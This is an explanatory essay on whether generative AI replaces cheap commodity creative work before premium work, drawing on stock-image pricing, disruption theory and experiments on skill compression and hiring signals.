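# Does automation of creative work begin in low-margin commodity segments?

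## What counts as cheap and premium creative work

Generative AI software produces text, images, audio or video on request, so buyers of creative work can use it instead of hiring a writer or licensing a picture from a library. When they do, economists call it substitution. A common claim in forecasts of AI's economic effects is that substitution begins with cheap, interchangeable work, such as product descriptions and generic office photographs, and moves to expensive work as the software improves.

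Forecasters care about the order in which creative work is automated because it would give them early warning. If cheap work is automated first and expensive work follows, a drop in postings for $50 articles this year can help them predict what will happen to $2,000 articles a few years later, and perhaps to other professions after that. If expensive work is never automated, or is automated at the same time, anyone relying on cheap work as a guide will get the timing wrong.

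Freelance writing, stock images, translation and stock music allow some test of whether automation begins in commodity work, because each market sorts its work into tiers. In the commodity tier, buyers treat the work as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. In the premium tier, they pay more for a particular quality or author, exclusivity, a guarantee or a known source.

### How the four markets sell their work

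Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that customers license for their own use. Subscription libraries such as Adobe Stock, which holds more than 900 million items, are at the cheap end. Adobe charges $29.99 a month for 10 credits and $199.99 a month for 750, and a standard image costs one credit. A customer who uses every credit pays $3.00 an image on the small plan and 27 cents on the large one. In July 2026, its rival Shutterstock opened a subscription with unlimited downloads from a collection of more than 83 million images, so each additional image costs the subscriber nothing within the company's fair-use limits (Shutterstock, 2026).

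Premium images cost far more. An undated TechRadar review of the picture agency Getty Images listed one small image at $175 and ten high-resolution images at $4,250, or $425 each, which is about 1,600 times the price of an image on Adobe's large plan. Part of the extra money buys legal protection. Customers can also pay for exclusive use of an image, which Getty will remove from its library for as long as they keep paying.

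Editorial images, meaning photographs and video of real news, sport and public figures, also cost more than ordinary stock. Shutterstock lists them at $199 for one, or $99.16 each in a pack of 25. According to Getty Images' *Help center*, the price of an ordinary creative image depends on its file size, while the price of a custom editorial licence depends on where the picture will appear, at what size, for how long, in which countries and whether anyone else may use it. The same photograph can therefore cost one client much more than it costs another.

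Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) assessed editorial and stock images separately when it reviewed a planned merger of Getty and Shutterstock. In *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the CMA concluded that the deal could substantially reduce competition in editorial content in the United Kingdom, but not in stock content worldwide. Tobitt (2026), in *Getty-Shutterstock merger could hit editorial images competition in UK, CMA warns*, reported that the regulator's provisional view of stock images rested partly on the growth of generative AI. The review is a useful outside check on the boundary between cheap and premium work, because the regulator had to ask what buyers could turn to instead.

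The boundary between cheap and premium work can move, though. In July 2026 Getty Images (2026) began selling subscriptions to its creative and editorial collections to individual professionals. Its revenue chief said that for this group, Getty's quality had often been "reserved for select projects". Such a change lowers the average price per download without lowering quality, so a forecaster who tracked only prices could mistake it for a collapse of the premium tier.

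Translators and agencies usually quote by the word, at a rate that depends on the language pair, the subject and the deadline. Bulk work, such as product listings, customer reviews and support pages, is the cheapest. Specialised work, such as contracts, patents and medical documents, costs more because the client is also paying for subject knowledge and for someone who will answer for mistakes. Literary translation is a separate trade with its own contracts, and a publisher may choose a translator by name. Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, usually at a lower rate, is now used across these tiers.

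In freelance writing, the cheap tier consists of short content jobs such as search-engine articles, product descriptions and social media posts. Clients advertise many of these on online platforms with a budget or an hourly rate, and writers bid for them. The premium tier includes technical manuals, speeches, investor reports and ghostwritten books. Clients often find writers for these through reputation or referral and never post an advertisement. Platforms record every posting and its budget, but private commissions leave no public record, so studies of platforms cover the lower and middle tiers much better than the top.

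Stock music is at the cheap end. A track on Adobe Stock costs one credit, the same as a photograph, or between 27 cents and $3.00. Production music is the next tier up. Composers write it for film, television and advertising, and the catalogue's owner commonly charges by use, so a license for a national commercial costs more than one for a training video. Commissioned scores are the top tier. A composer writes for one film or game and negotiates a fee that depends on the budget, the minutes of music and who keeps the rights.

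### Price, margin, skill and stakes

Forecasters who speak of "low-margin commodity work" conflate several properties that may not occur together. Price is what the buyer pays, and margin is the share of that price the seller keeps after costs. Skill is the ability needed to do the work, and stakes are what the buyer loses if the work is wrong.

Image libraries can sell cheap work at high margins. Shutterstock's licences are among the cheapest creative goods on sale, yet Shutterstock (2026) reported an adjusted EBITDA margin of 27.5% for 2025. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of past investments), or roughly the profit from running the business. Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives a margin of 27.2% for the second quarter of 2026. Shutterstock's revenue fell from $267.0 million to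 $221.8 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the company kept adjusted EBITDA at 29% of sales (Shutterstock, 2026).

These margins are an incomplete measure of financial health. Shutterstock's "adjusted" figure also leaves out share-based pay, some severance costs and the costs of the merger, and its 2025 net income, after all costs, was only 4.6% of revenue. Getty's net loss in the second quarter of 2026 was 37.4% of revenue, and it owed $2.1 billion. Despite its healthy operating margin, Getty entered Chapter 11, the US procedure for restructuring debts under court protection, as Templado (2026) reported in October in *Getty Images files for bankruptcy protection*. *Getty Images to go private after restructuring deal*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that holders of Getty's unsecured bonds agreed to retire $270 million of notes.

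Both margins are also company-wide, so neither is the margin on cheap licences alone. Shutterstock earned 21% of its 2025 revenue from data, distribution and services, and Getty's total includes its editorial business.

Photographers earn little per download. Shutterstock pays contributors at least 10 cents per download, even when their percentage would come to less, according to its help page *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?* Customers on large subscription packs pay as little as 20 to 30 cents a download, so Shutterstock keeps 10 to 20 cents. A photographer who spent $500 on a shoot would need 5,000 downloads at the minimum rate to recover that. Under Adobe's *Royalty rates for content*, photographers receive 33% of the net price, or 99 cents for an image on the $29.99 plan.

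Adobe can lose money on subscribers to its large plans. Contributors receive at least 33 cents for each standard image on these plans, while a subscriber who uses all 750 credits pays only 27 cents per image. A customer who downloads more than about 606 photographs in a month costs Adobe more in royalties than the subscription brings in. The plan is profitable only because most customers, presumably, leave credits unused. The same image at the same list price can therefore earn Adobe a good margin or a negative one, depending on how many credits the subscriber uses.

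Whether a segment is "low-margin" depends on whose margin is measured. A stock photo library can respond to competition from AI by cutting prices, since another download costs it little beyond the royalty, but a photographer earning 10 cents a download has no room to cut and may stop uploading. Margin hardly applies to freelance writers, whose main input is their own time, so hourly earnings are a better measure for them.

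Price doesn't reliably reflect skill either. A well-lit photograph of a surgeon at work takes skill, equipment and permission, but it sells for 27 cents because hundreds of millions of other images are available. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, grades the difficulty of tasks without looking at pay. It rates them on four dimensions: how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context the worker needs. A task that scores high on at least three counts as complex. By that standard, writing a product description from a specification sheet is simple, and writing a company's annual report is probably complex.

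Easy work can cost more when mistakes have serious consequences. A certified translation of a birth certificate follows a fixed form, and the client pays more for the certification and the translator's liability than for the translation itself. But work can also be low-priced when mistakes are serious, as with a short allergy warning on a food label. Buyers might therefore be slow to automate certified translations and might automate allergy warnings too early.

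AI exposure scores estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several sets of these scores and found that better-paid occupations are more exposed in all of them. This is compatible with the claim that cheap work is automated first, because the scores compare different occupations, such as translators and cleaners, while the claim is about cheap and expensive work within one market. The scores also measure only whether automation is technically feasible. They leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether anyone adopts it, so a high score is not evidence that buyers have replaced workers.

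### The claim in four parts

With those distinctions in place, the claim divides into four statements that a researcher can test separately:

1. Cheap tiers lose sales to generative AI before dearer tiers do.
2. Cheap tiers lose a larger share of their sales.
3. The losses later reach dearer tiers.
4. The price tier itself produces this pattern, and not something that tends to accompany a low price, such as a short text, a simple brief or a low cost of error.

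Any of these statements could be true while the others are false. For example, sales of generic photographs might fall by half in two years while sales of news photographs don't fall at all in twenty. The statements about timing and size would then be true, but forecasters would have no early warning. Forecasters need the statement about spread most, but it takes the longest to test because researchers have to wait to see whether the premium tiers are affected.

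If low prices don't themselves cause early automation, the pattern may not carry over to other industries. Suppose that short, self-contained jobs are easy to automate and, in writing, also happen to be cheap. A forecaster who learned from writing that cheap jobs are automated first would then make the wrong prediction for a trade where short jobs are expensive, such as certified translation. Testing whether price is the cause requires comparing jobs that differ in price but are alike in length, brief and stakes, and such pairs are hard to find.

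### Measuring a fall

Demand for writing and translation on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50% in the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. To attribute such a fall to AI, a researcher must estimate what demand would have been without AI. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

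On a hypothetical platform, clients post 1,000 cheap writing jobs in the month before a chatbot's release and 600 a year later, a fall of 40%. Expensive writing jobs fall 15%, from 200 to 170. Event photography jobs, which need a photographer on site, fall 10%, from 500 to 450. If writing jobs would also have fallen 10% without the chatbot, the chatbot accounts for 30 percentage points of the fall in cheap jobs and 5 points of the fall in expensive ones.

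The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have kept moving together without the release. Researchers can check whether they moved together before the release, but not what would have happened afterwards without it. The release can also affect the comparison group. If clients used the money they saved on articles to hire more photographers, demand for photography would be higher than it would have been without the release, and the estimated effect on writing would be too large.

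Which segment loses more also depends on the unit of measurement. In the example, the chatbot removes 300 cheap jobs at $50 each and 10 expensive jobs at $2,000 each. Cheap writing loses a larger share of its work, but expensive writing loses more money, $20,000 compared with $15,000.

Researchers must also decide what to sort into tiers. On a platform they can sort jobs by budget, and they should use budgets from before the release. Otherwise, a client who cuts an offer from $500 to $50 moves the job into the cheap tier and makes that tier look less affected than it is. They can also sort workers by past earnings or experience. Libraries report by product line, so studies of images and music often have to sort by collection or type of licence. These choices can lead to different results even when every study is accurate. For example, a writer with high earnings may fill the gaps between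 large commissions with short, cheap articles. If those articles disappear, a study of jobs will record a loss in the cheap tier, while a study of workers will record a loss among the well paid.

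## The case that automation starts with cheap work and climbs

In the 1990s, Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the idea that new technology enters a market at the cheap end. He used this theory, which he called disruptive innovation, to explain why well-run companies kept losing their markets to small rivals with inferior products. If the theory holds for creative work, AI will take over product descriptions and generic photographs first, and sellers of better work will feel safe until the software catches up with them.

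### How steel mini-mills moved upmarket

Steel is one of Christensen's best-known cases. Integrated mills, the large and established plants, smelt iron ore in blast furnaces, while the much smaller mini-mills melt scrap in electric furnaces. According to Missouri S&T's *Disruptive Innovation Theory*, an explainer by the Clayton Christensen Institute, the new process cut costs by 20% in the mid-1960s. At first it could make only the lowest grades of steel, such as rebar, the bars set in concrete. Rebar buyers didn't need anything better, so they bought the cheaper product.

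The integrated mills could have built mini-mills. But their gross margin on rebar was just 7%, while mini-mills earned more than 20%. To an integrated mill's finance chief, converting capacity to higher grades made more sense than investing to defend the company's worst business. Christensen told a conference audience that the big mills' response was "not to fight but to flee", Digital Commerce 360 reported. The mini-mills improved and followed them into structural steel and then sheet, and each time the integrated mills had the same reason to give way.

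The theory expects entrants and incumbents to move only upmarket because both seek profit. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) credits this part of the explanation to economic modelling by Ron Adner and Peter Zemsky. As a cheap product improves, it becomes acceptable to more kinds of customer, so the entrant gains by moving up, while the incumbent gains by retreating to tiers the entrant can't yet reach.

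The theory also requires an opening for new competitors at the low end of the market. Christensen argued that this opening appears because established companies improve their products faster than customers' needs grow, so the least demanding customers pay for quality they don't use. He called this overshoot. A small business is in roughly this position when it buys a professionally lit photograph for a blog post few people will read.

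Christensen and colleagues distinguish this low-end disruption from new-market disruption, in which the entrant sells to people who previously bought nothing. Sony first sold transistor radios to teenagers, and later used transistors in televisions to take customers from established makers such as RCA. If a café owner puts an AI picture on a menu that would otherwise have had none, no photographer loses a sale. New uses like this don't replace existing work, but the software's makers can build on them to take existing customers later.

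*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) is an independent check of Christensen's steel story, using US census data on individual plants from 1963 to 2002. Mini-mills made 24% of hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. In sheet, the higher-quality product, they had only about 15% of shipments in 1997, after which their share rose substantially. The order was as Christensen described it, but mini-mills took about three decades to get from rebar to a modest share of sheet. The integrated mills closed their weaker plants but didn't disappear, and by 2002 the average survivor was as productive as a mini-mill.

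According to a footnote in the same study, however, steelmakers used electric furnaces mainly for specialty steels before the 1960s. The technology therefore began in an expensive niche, and only the method of using it to make ordinary steel cheaply began at the bottom of the market.

Creative work will probably follow a different path from steel, even if the order is the same. The integrated mills gave up rebar because it earned them almost nothing, whereas Shutterstock has kept an adjusted EBITDA margin above 27% despite its low prices. A library with margins like that has good reason to defend its market. Automation could also spread to expensive work faster than it did in steel. Mini-mills had to raise money for better furnaces and new plants before they could make sheet, but a new AI model can improve product descriptions and annual reports on the same day, and its developer may charge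 the same subscription for both. If buyers still adopt it for cheap work first, the reason must be their own costs and risks.

### When a buyer gains by switching

Suppose a buyer is choosing between work from a person or library and work from an AI tool. Switching pays when

**H − A > C + r × L**

Here H is the human price and A the AI price, so the left side is the saving. C is how much more the buyer would spend checking the AI's work than checking a person's. The extra chance that the AI's work fails is r, and L is the loss if it does, so rL is the average cost per job of the additional failures. The figures below are illustrative.

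A company needs a picture for a blog post. A stock image costs $10, and an AI image costs $0.10. Checking the AI image for mistakes takes $1 worth of someone's time. The AI image also carries a 2% higher risk of a failure that would cost $50, say to replace the picture and answer complaints. The company saves $9.90 and takes on $1 of checking and $1 of expected loss, so it should switch.

The same company is planning an advertising campaign. A licence for the main photograph costs $3,000, and a comparable AI image costs $50. Checking the AI image takes $300 of a designer's and a lawyer's time. The image also carries a 5% extra risk of a failure that would cost $100,000, such as having to withdraw the campaign because the image includes someone else's trademark. The AI image saves $2,950, but the checking and the expected loss come to $5,300. The company should stay with the photograph until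 the extra risk falls below 2.65%, where the expected loss equals the $2,650 saved after checking.

The break-even risk makes the two jobs easier to compare. It is the saving after checking, divided by the loss from failure.

| Job (illustrative) | Saving after checking | Loss from failure | Switch when extra risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 blog image | $8.90 | $50 | 17.8% |
| $3,000 licence, large campaign | $2,650 | $100,000 | 2.65% |
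| $3,000 licence, small campaign | $2,650 | $10,000 | 26.5% |

As AI tools become more reliable, the extra risk of using them falls. If it fell at the same rate for every job, blog images would go to AI well before large campaigns. Automation would then climb from cheap to expensive work, as in Christensen's account, even if incumbents didn't retreat from the cheap work.

But the third row reverses the order. A $3,000 licence for the small campaign, where failure costs a tenth as much as in the large one, goes to AI before the $10 blog image does. The saving on expensive work is about 300 times larger in these examples, which pulls buyers toward automating it first. If AI adds the same risk to both jobs, cheap work goes first only when the potential loss rises faster than the price. The large campaign meets that condition because its potential loss is 2,000 times the blog image's, but the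 small campaign's is only 200 times as large.

Stakes often do seem to rise faster than prices, because competition between photographers holds down the price of a good picture but nothing similar limits the cost of a failed campaign. The manager who chose the AI image may also lose more than the formula includes. A company that runs hundreds of campaigns can average out its losses, but a manager blamed for one of them can't, and may want a far lower risk before switching.

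One-off costs also favour starting with cheap work, because buyers tend to purchase it in bulk. Suppose a company's lawyers charge $2,000 to review an AI tool's terms. If the company uses the tool for 500 blog images, the fee adds $4 to each, and the company still saves $3.90 an image. A company that buys one campaign photograph a year has to recover the whole $2,000 from that purchase.

At the bottom of the market, though, there may be little to save. A subscriber who pays 27 cents per stock image can save at most 27 cents on each by using AI, and a dollar of extra checking would cancel the saving. The formula therefore implies that cheap but not negligible purchases are the most likely to be automated first, provided they are low-stakes and frequent.

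### What Upwork has seen on its own platform

Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, concluded in *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) that AI is replacing "the lowest-value, most transactional jobs". The report named content writing and sales copywriting as the clearest recent cases, after earlier findings for writing and translation. Demand also weakened in market research and data extraction after OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, and in photography as image generators improved.

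Work with higher stakes held up better. Freelancers' earnings grew by more than 5% over the year in categories that included corporate and contract law, financial planning and accounting. They also grew in virtual administrative assistance, which is usually among the cheaper services on such platforms. Upwork says this is because clients don't trust AI to manage their work and personal information unaided. If so, a cheap service has survived because mistakes would be serious, which is better evidence for the buyer's formula than for a rule about price.

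Upwork has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it earns money when clients hire people through its site, and its report in part argues that they should keep doing so. A finding that AI takes only the simplest jobs, in categories that make up a very small share of the platform's sales, reassures clients, freelancers and investors. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* presented the findings in much the same way. The data cover millions of job posts, but the report's charts show changes in earnings by category of work, not by the price of each job. A fall in total earnings from copywriting could come from the loss of many $50 jobs or a few $5,000 ones. Academic studies that sort Upwork's jobs and freelancers individually are a better test of which jobs were lost.

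The company has more reason to play down the losses than to invent them, so its admission that substitution is happening is more credible than its assurance that the substitution is "limited and transitional". Its findings also date from the first half of 2025, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

Upwork expects displaced freelancers to learn the new tools and move to higher-level work such as content strategy and creative art direction. This may be good advice for an individual writer, but the integrated steel mills also moved upmarket. If Christensen's account applies, freelancers who do the same get some years of better-paid work before the software can do that work too. How many years depends on how quickly the extra risk falls.

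### How well the theory has predicted

Disruption theory has a contested record, which matters to anyone using it to forecast AI. In 2014 the historian Jill Lepore argued in *The New Yorker* that Christensen had chosen his cases to fit, and that companies he counted as failures had often done well. US Steel, for example, was supposedly a victim of the mini-mills but was still the country's largest steel producer. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Well, That About Wraps It Up for Clayton Christensen* (2014) sided with her and showed how easy such stories are to construct by giving a plausible account of how the telephone disrupted the horse and made the Model T Ford a success, then admitting that the account was made up. But EdSurge's *Disputing the Theory Behind Disruptive Innovation* (2014) quoted the journalist Will Oremus, who wrote that Lepore's cherry-picked counterexamples settled no more than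 Christensen's cherry-picked examples did.

Michael Raynor, who wrote *The Innovator's Solution* with Christensen, defended the theory in *Of waves and ripples*. He compared US Steel with Nucor, the leading mini-mill company. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million. By 2012 they were about level, at $19.3 billion and $19.4 billion. US Steel had survived, but Nucor had grown almost a thousandfold by starting at the bottom of the market. This is a fair defense for steel, though Raynor conceded that case studies can't test a theory's predictive power.

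In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh consulted experts on 77 examples that Christensen and Raynor had used. They asked whether the established companies had been steadily improving their products, had overshot their customers' needs, had been able to respond, and had floundered because of the disruption. Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. The experts saw no overshoot in 78% of cases, and in 38% the new technology had not displaced the established companies.

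These results weaken Christensen's explanation more than the order he described, because King and Baatartogtokh didn't count how often entrants began with cheap products and moved up. Overshoot, the condition that failed most often, may also be unnecessary. Ezra Zuckerman of MIT replied that it isn't core to the theory. The buyer's formula also works without it, because a customer who uses all of a product's quality may still accept slightly worse for much less money. But the 38% is a serious problem for forecasters. It comes from cases that the theory's proponents had picked as good examples, so the rate among all promising cheap technologies is probably higher.

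For steel itself, King and Baatartogtokh attribute much of the decline to pension and health-care commitments that became unaffordable once trade protection ended. Those costs surely hurt, but they don't easily explain which integrated mills closed. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that closures came in the products where integrated mills competed directly with mini-mills, whereas a company's pension bill would have burdened its sheet plants too.

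Proponents of disruption theory have also reported tests of its predictions. In a 2004 book, Christensen and two co-authors forecast outcomes in six industries, and Christensen and colleagues count four of the forecasts as correct. This is weak support, because if each forecast were an even bet, coin tosses would do at least as well about a third of the time. Raynor ran a better test with 48 ventures that Intel had launched. Business students tried to pick the survivors from disguised business plans, then received basic instruction in disruption theory and tried again with new plans. Their accuracy rose by up to 50%. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of disruption. The students were also predicting whether a venture would last, not when a technology would reach the next tier of a market.

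Disruption theory has made some clearly wrong predictions about this climb. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound, cheaper and simpler than X-ray imaging, would displace it. Instead, X-ray tomography improved and magnetic resonance imaging arrived. Ultrasound improved more slowly than these rivals and settled into specialised uses such as prenatal care. Whether generative AI stalls in the same way depends on whether photographers, writers and translators can raise the quality of premium work as quickly as the software improves.

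## The case that skilled, well-paid workers lose most

Some economists expect skilled, well-paid workers to lose most because they think AI improves cheap work faster than premium work. In their view, AI helps weaker workers produce fluent prose with the right format and a sensible structure, which stronger workers could already do. As the difference between them shrinks, buyers have less reason to pay extra for stronger workers, so they hire cheaper people instead.

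Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched the text of patents to job tasks and US earnings records. Earnings fell for workers of all kinds after earlier labour-saving technologies arrived, while technologies that helped people do their jobs mainly hurt older or highly paid workers. Across occupations, a model by Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) predicts that AI will favour lower-paid work that needs less education, the reverse of past trends. But comparing occupations gives only indirect evidence about how AI affects strong and weak writers competing for the same job.

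### Experiments on skill compression

The direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers, an effect known as skill compression. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports. Everyone did the first task unaided, as a measure of skill, and half could use ChatGPT on the second. Evaluators from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time and scored 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved their grades most, while those who had done well mainly finished faster.

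Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the same pattern in a real workplace. Their *Generative AI at Work* covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, which introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The developers had trained the assistant on the company's past chats, so it passed some of the best agents' methods to everyone else.

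Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the less creative writers' stories as more novel and better written when the writers had seen the ideas, but the more creative writers gained little.

These experiments used models from 2020 to 2023, which are far weaker than today's. Their grading scales also favour compression to some extent, because someone who already scores near the top has little room to improve. Many participants barely worked with the tool. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains may reflect "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's text unchanged. A novice who does that has not become a better writer, and a client could use the AI directly instead.

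### How a smaller gap changes fees

Suppose a novice's article scores 50 out of 100 and an expert's scores 80. With AI, the scores rise to 75 and 85, and the gap in quality that a buyer pays the expert extra for falls from 30 points to 10.

Suppose each point is worth $4 to the buyer and the novice charges $100. Before AI, the buyer would choose the expert at any fee up to $220, which is the novice's $100 plus $120 for the 30 extra points. With AI, the limit is $140. An expert who charges $200 now loses the job to the novice, despite writing better articles than before.

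The novice gains work in this example only because the buyer still needs a writer. If the software could produce an article worth 70 points by itself, at almost no cost, the novice would add 5 points and the expert 15.

| Highest fee the buyer would pay (illustrative) | No AI | Writers use AI | Buyer can also use AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (charges $100 while buyers need a writer) | $100 | $100 | $20 |
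| Expert | $220 | $140 | $60 |

In the last column, the novice has lost 80% of the original fee and the expert 73%, though the expert has lost twice as much in dollars. The argument that experts lose most is therefore most persuasive for the middle column, where the writer uses AI as a tool. The first two experiments fit that column by design. Noy and Zhang paid their participants to write, and the support agents already had jobs, so nobody could choose to do without the worker.

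Some employers seem to be using AI in place of novices. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI cut hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, although effects in Denmark were below 1%. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new US graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and suggests that AI may be partly responsible. If AI helped novices most and employers still wanted people to do the work, demand for novices should have risen.

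### The theory of commoditization

Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, explain how wages can fall even when every task still needs a worker. Their examples are fast food, warehouses and customer service, not AI. A job in their model consists of many tasks. The firm can standardise some of them, and then its technology determines the result whoever does the work. On the remaining tasks, the result depends on the worker. A job's output is

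**output = zˢ × q¹⁻ˢ**

Here z is the quality of the firm's technology, q is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised. If one worker has four times the q of another, the better one produces four times as much when s is zero, twice as much when s is 0.5, and only 15% more when s is 0.9. At 0.9, the firm has little reason to keep looking for the better worker.

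The model also assumes that firms and workers need time to find each other, and that jobs are durable, meaning a position keeps its value when a worker leaves. A firm that will accept almost anyone can refill a durable position quickly, so it can pay less. The model predicts that at firms with good technology, enough standardisation raises output per worker, lowers hiring standards and wages, and fills vacancies faster.

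Fukui and colleagues estimated the size of these effects by fitting the model to US firms in the 1980s and then letting firms invest in standardisation. In the model, firms with at least 10,000 employees raised s from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rose by more than 25%, but their wages fell by about 8% and the cost of making a hire by nearly 40%.

For creative work, the model suggests that a client with a good AI tool will care less about which writer operates it, spend less time searching and pay less. But it doesn't by itself predict that experts lose most, because workers in the model start out identical and q measures how well someone fits a particular job, which they learn only when they meet the employer. That prediction requires assuming that q also reflects lasting skill, which seems reasonable for writing.

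The model's other assumptions fit creative freelancing less well. If identical firms all standardise, workers' share of output doesn't change, because a McDonald's employee can easily move to Burger King. Clients who all subscribe to the same AI tool are closer to that case than to a few giant firms with their own technology. The model also relies on durable jobs, which is a doubtful assumption for freelancing. A company that publishes an article every week has something like a permanent position, but a client who needs one brochure does not. When Fukui and colleagues assumed that unfilled positions were worthless, standardisation still lowered wages, but it also lowered output per worker, and workers' share of output rose. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, criticises the reliance on durable jobs and asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised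 more over time.

Expert pay can also fall for reasons outside the model. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, argue that AI lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation. More people can then compete for the work, and wages depend on whether productivity grows faster than the skill loses its scarcity. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, contends that clients pay little for correcting AI drafts because they think almost anyone can do it, even though spotting mistakes in a fluent draft takes skill. This is a position paper that draws partly on an unfinished interview study, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. If Rajpal is right, experts could lose their pay premium even on jobs where they are still much better than novices.

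### When applications stop identifying the best workers

Clients usually have to choose a freelancer before seeing the work. A tailored application used to help them choose, because it took effort and strong candidates could write one more easily than weak ones. Economists call such an application a signal. If AI can write a tailored letter in seconds, the signal loses its value, and strong applicants become harder to identify even if their advantage at the job hasn't changed.

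In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, this advantage shrank sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job.

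Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market as if none of the proposals were useful to employers. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled when employers could compare little besides price. Ratings and other visible facts about workers helped little because they accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

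The 19% is a simulated result for a market in which proposals are useless, and the raw data show no such clear move towards cheap bidders. The average winning bid fell 4.6%, from $113.24 before ChatGPT to $107.98 after it, almost the same as the 4.4% fall in the average of all bids.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same platform, which launched an AI proposal writer in April 2023. Workers whose earlier letters had been less tailored improved most, as skill compression would predict. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers paid more attention to the platform's reputation scores instead, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch.

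If employers respond this way, capable newcomers lose out rather than established experts with long records. A well-known speechwriter who gets commissions by referral does not need a cover letter. The damage may still be greater in writing than in coding, because a writer's proposal is also a sample of their work. AI can therefore make writers' skill harder to judge and also narrow the differences in what they deliver.

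The effect also depends on whose applications AI improves most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing. When applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators' accuracy in picking out the good ones fell by 4 to 9%, but it rose for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. According to the paper, ChatGPT helped the experts in this group significantly more than the non-experts, which made them easier to tell apart. A translator with deep legal knowledge and awkward English might benefit in the same way.

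### How to tell the two positions apart

If AI replaces cheap work first, postings should fall for cheap jobs before expensive ones, and writers who live on expensive jobs should be safe for a while. If skill compression matters more, clients offering similar jobs should move towards cheaper writers, and experienced writers should lose their pay advantage. The cheap tier need not shrink first and might even grow as novices take over jobs that experts used to do. In early evidence from Upwork, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found suggestive signs that top freelancers were hit hardest, and Siddiq and Zhang (2026) detected a shift towards lower-priced workers in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*.

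Both patterns could appear in the same market. Clients might stop paying writers for $50 product descriptions and also hire writers who charge $300 for articles that used to cost $500.

### Hard tasks may favour experts

The argument for skill compression is weakest where AI makes mistakes that only an expert would notice. More than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. On complex tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether strong or weak workers gain more.

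In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, using it improved the scores of below-average consultants by 43% and those of the rest by 17%. The experiment also included a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong unless the user combined the figures with details from interviews. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. AI therefore narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on the easier tasks but introduced a new risk of error on the harder one, which gives a client who can't check the answer reason to pay for someone who can.

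In a field experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Writing an annual report takes similar judgement, since the writer has to decide which of several plausible drafts is accurate and suits the company.

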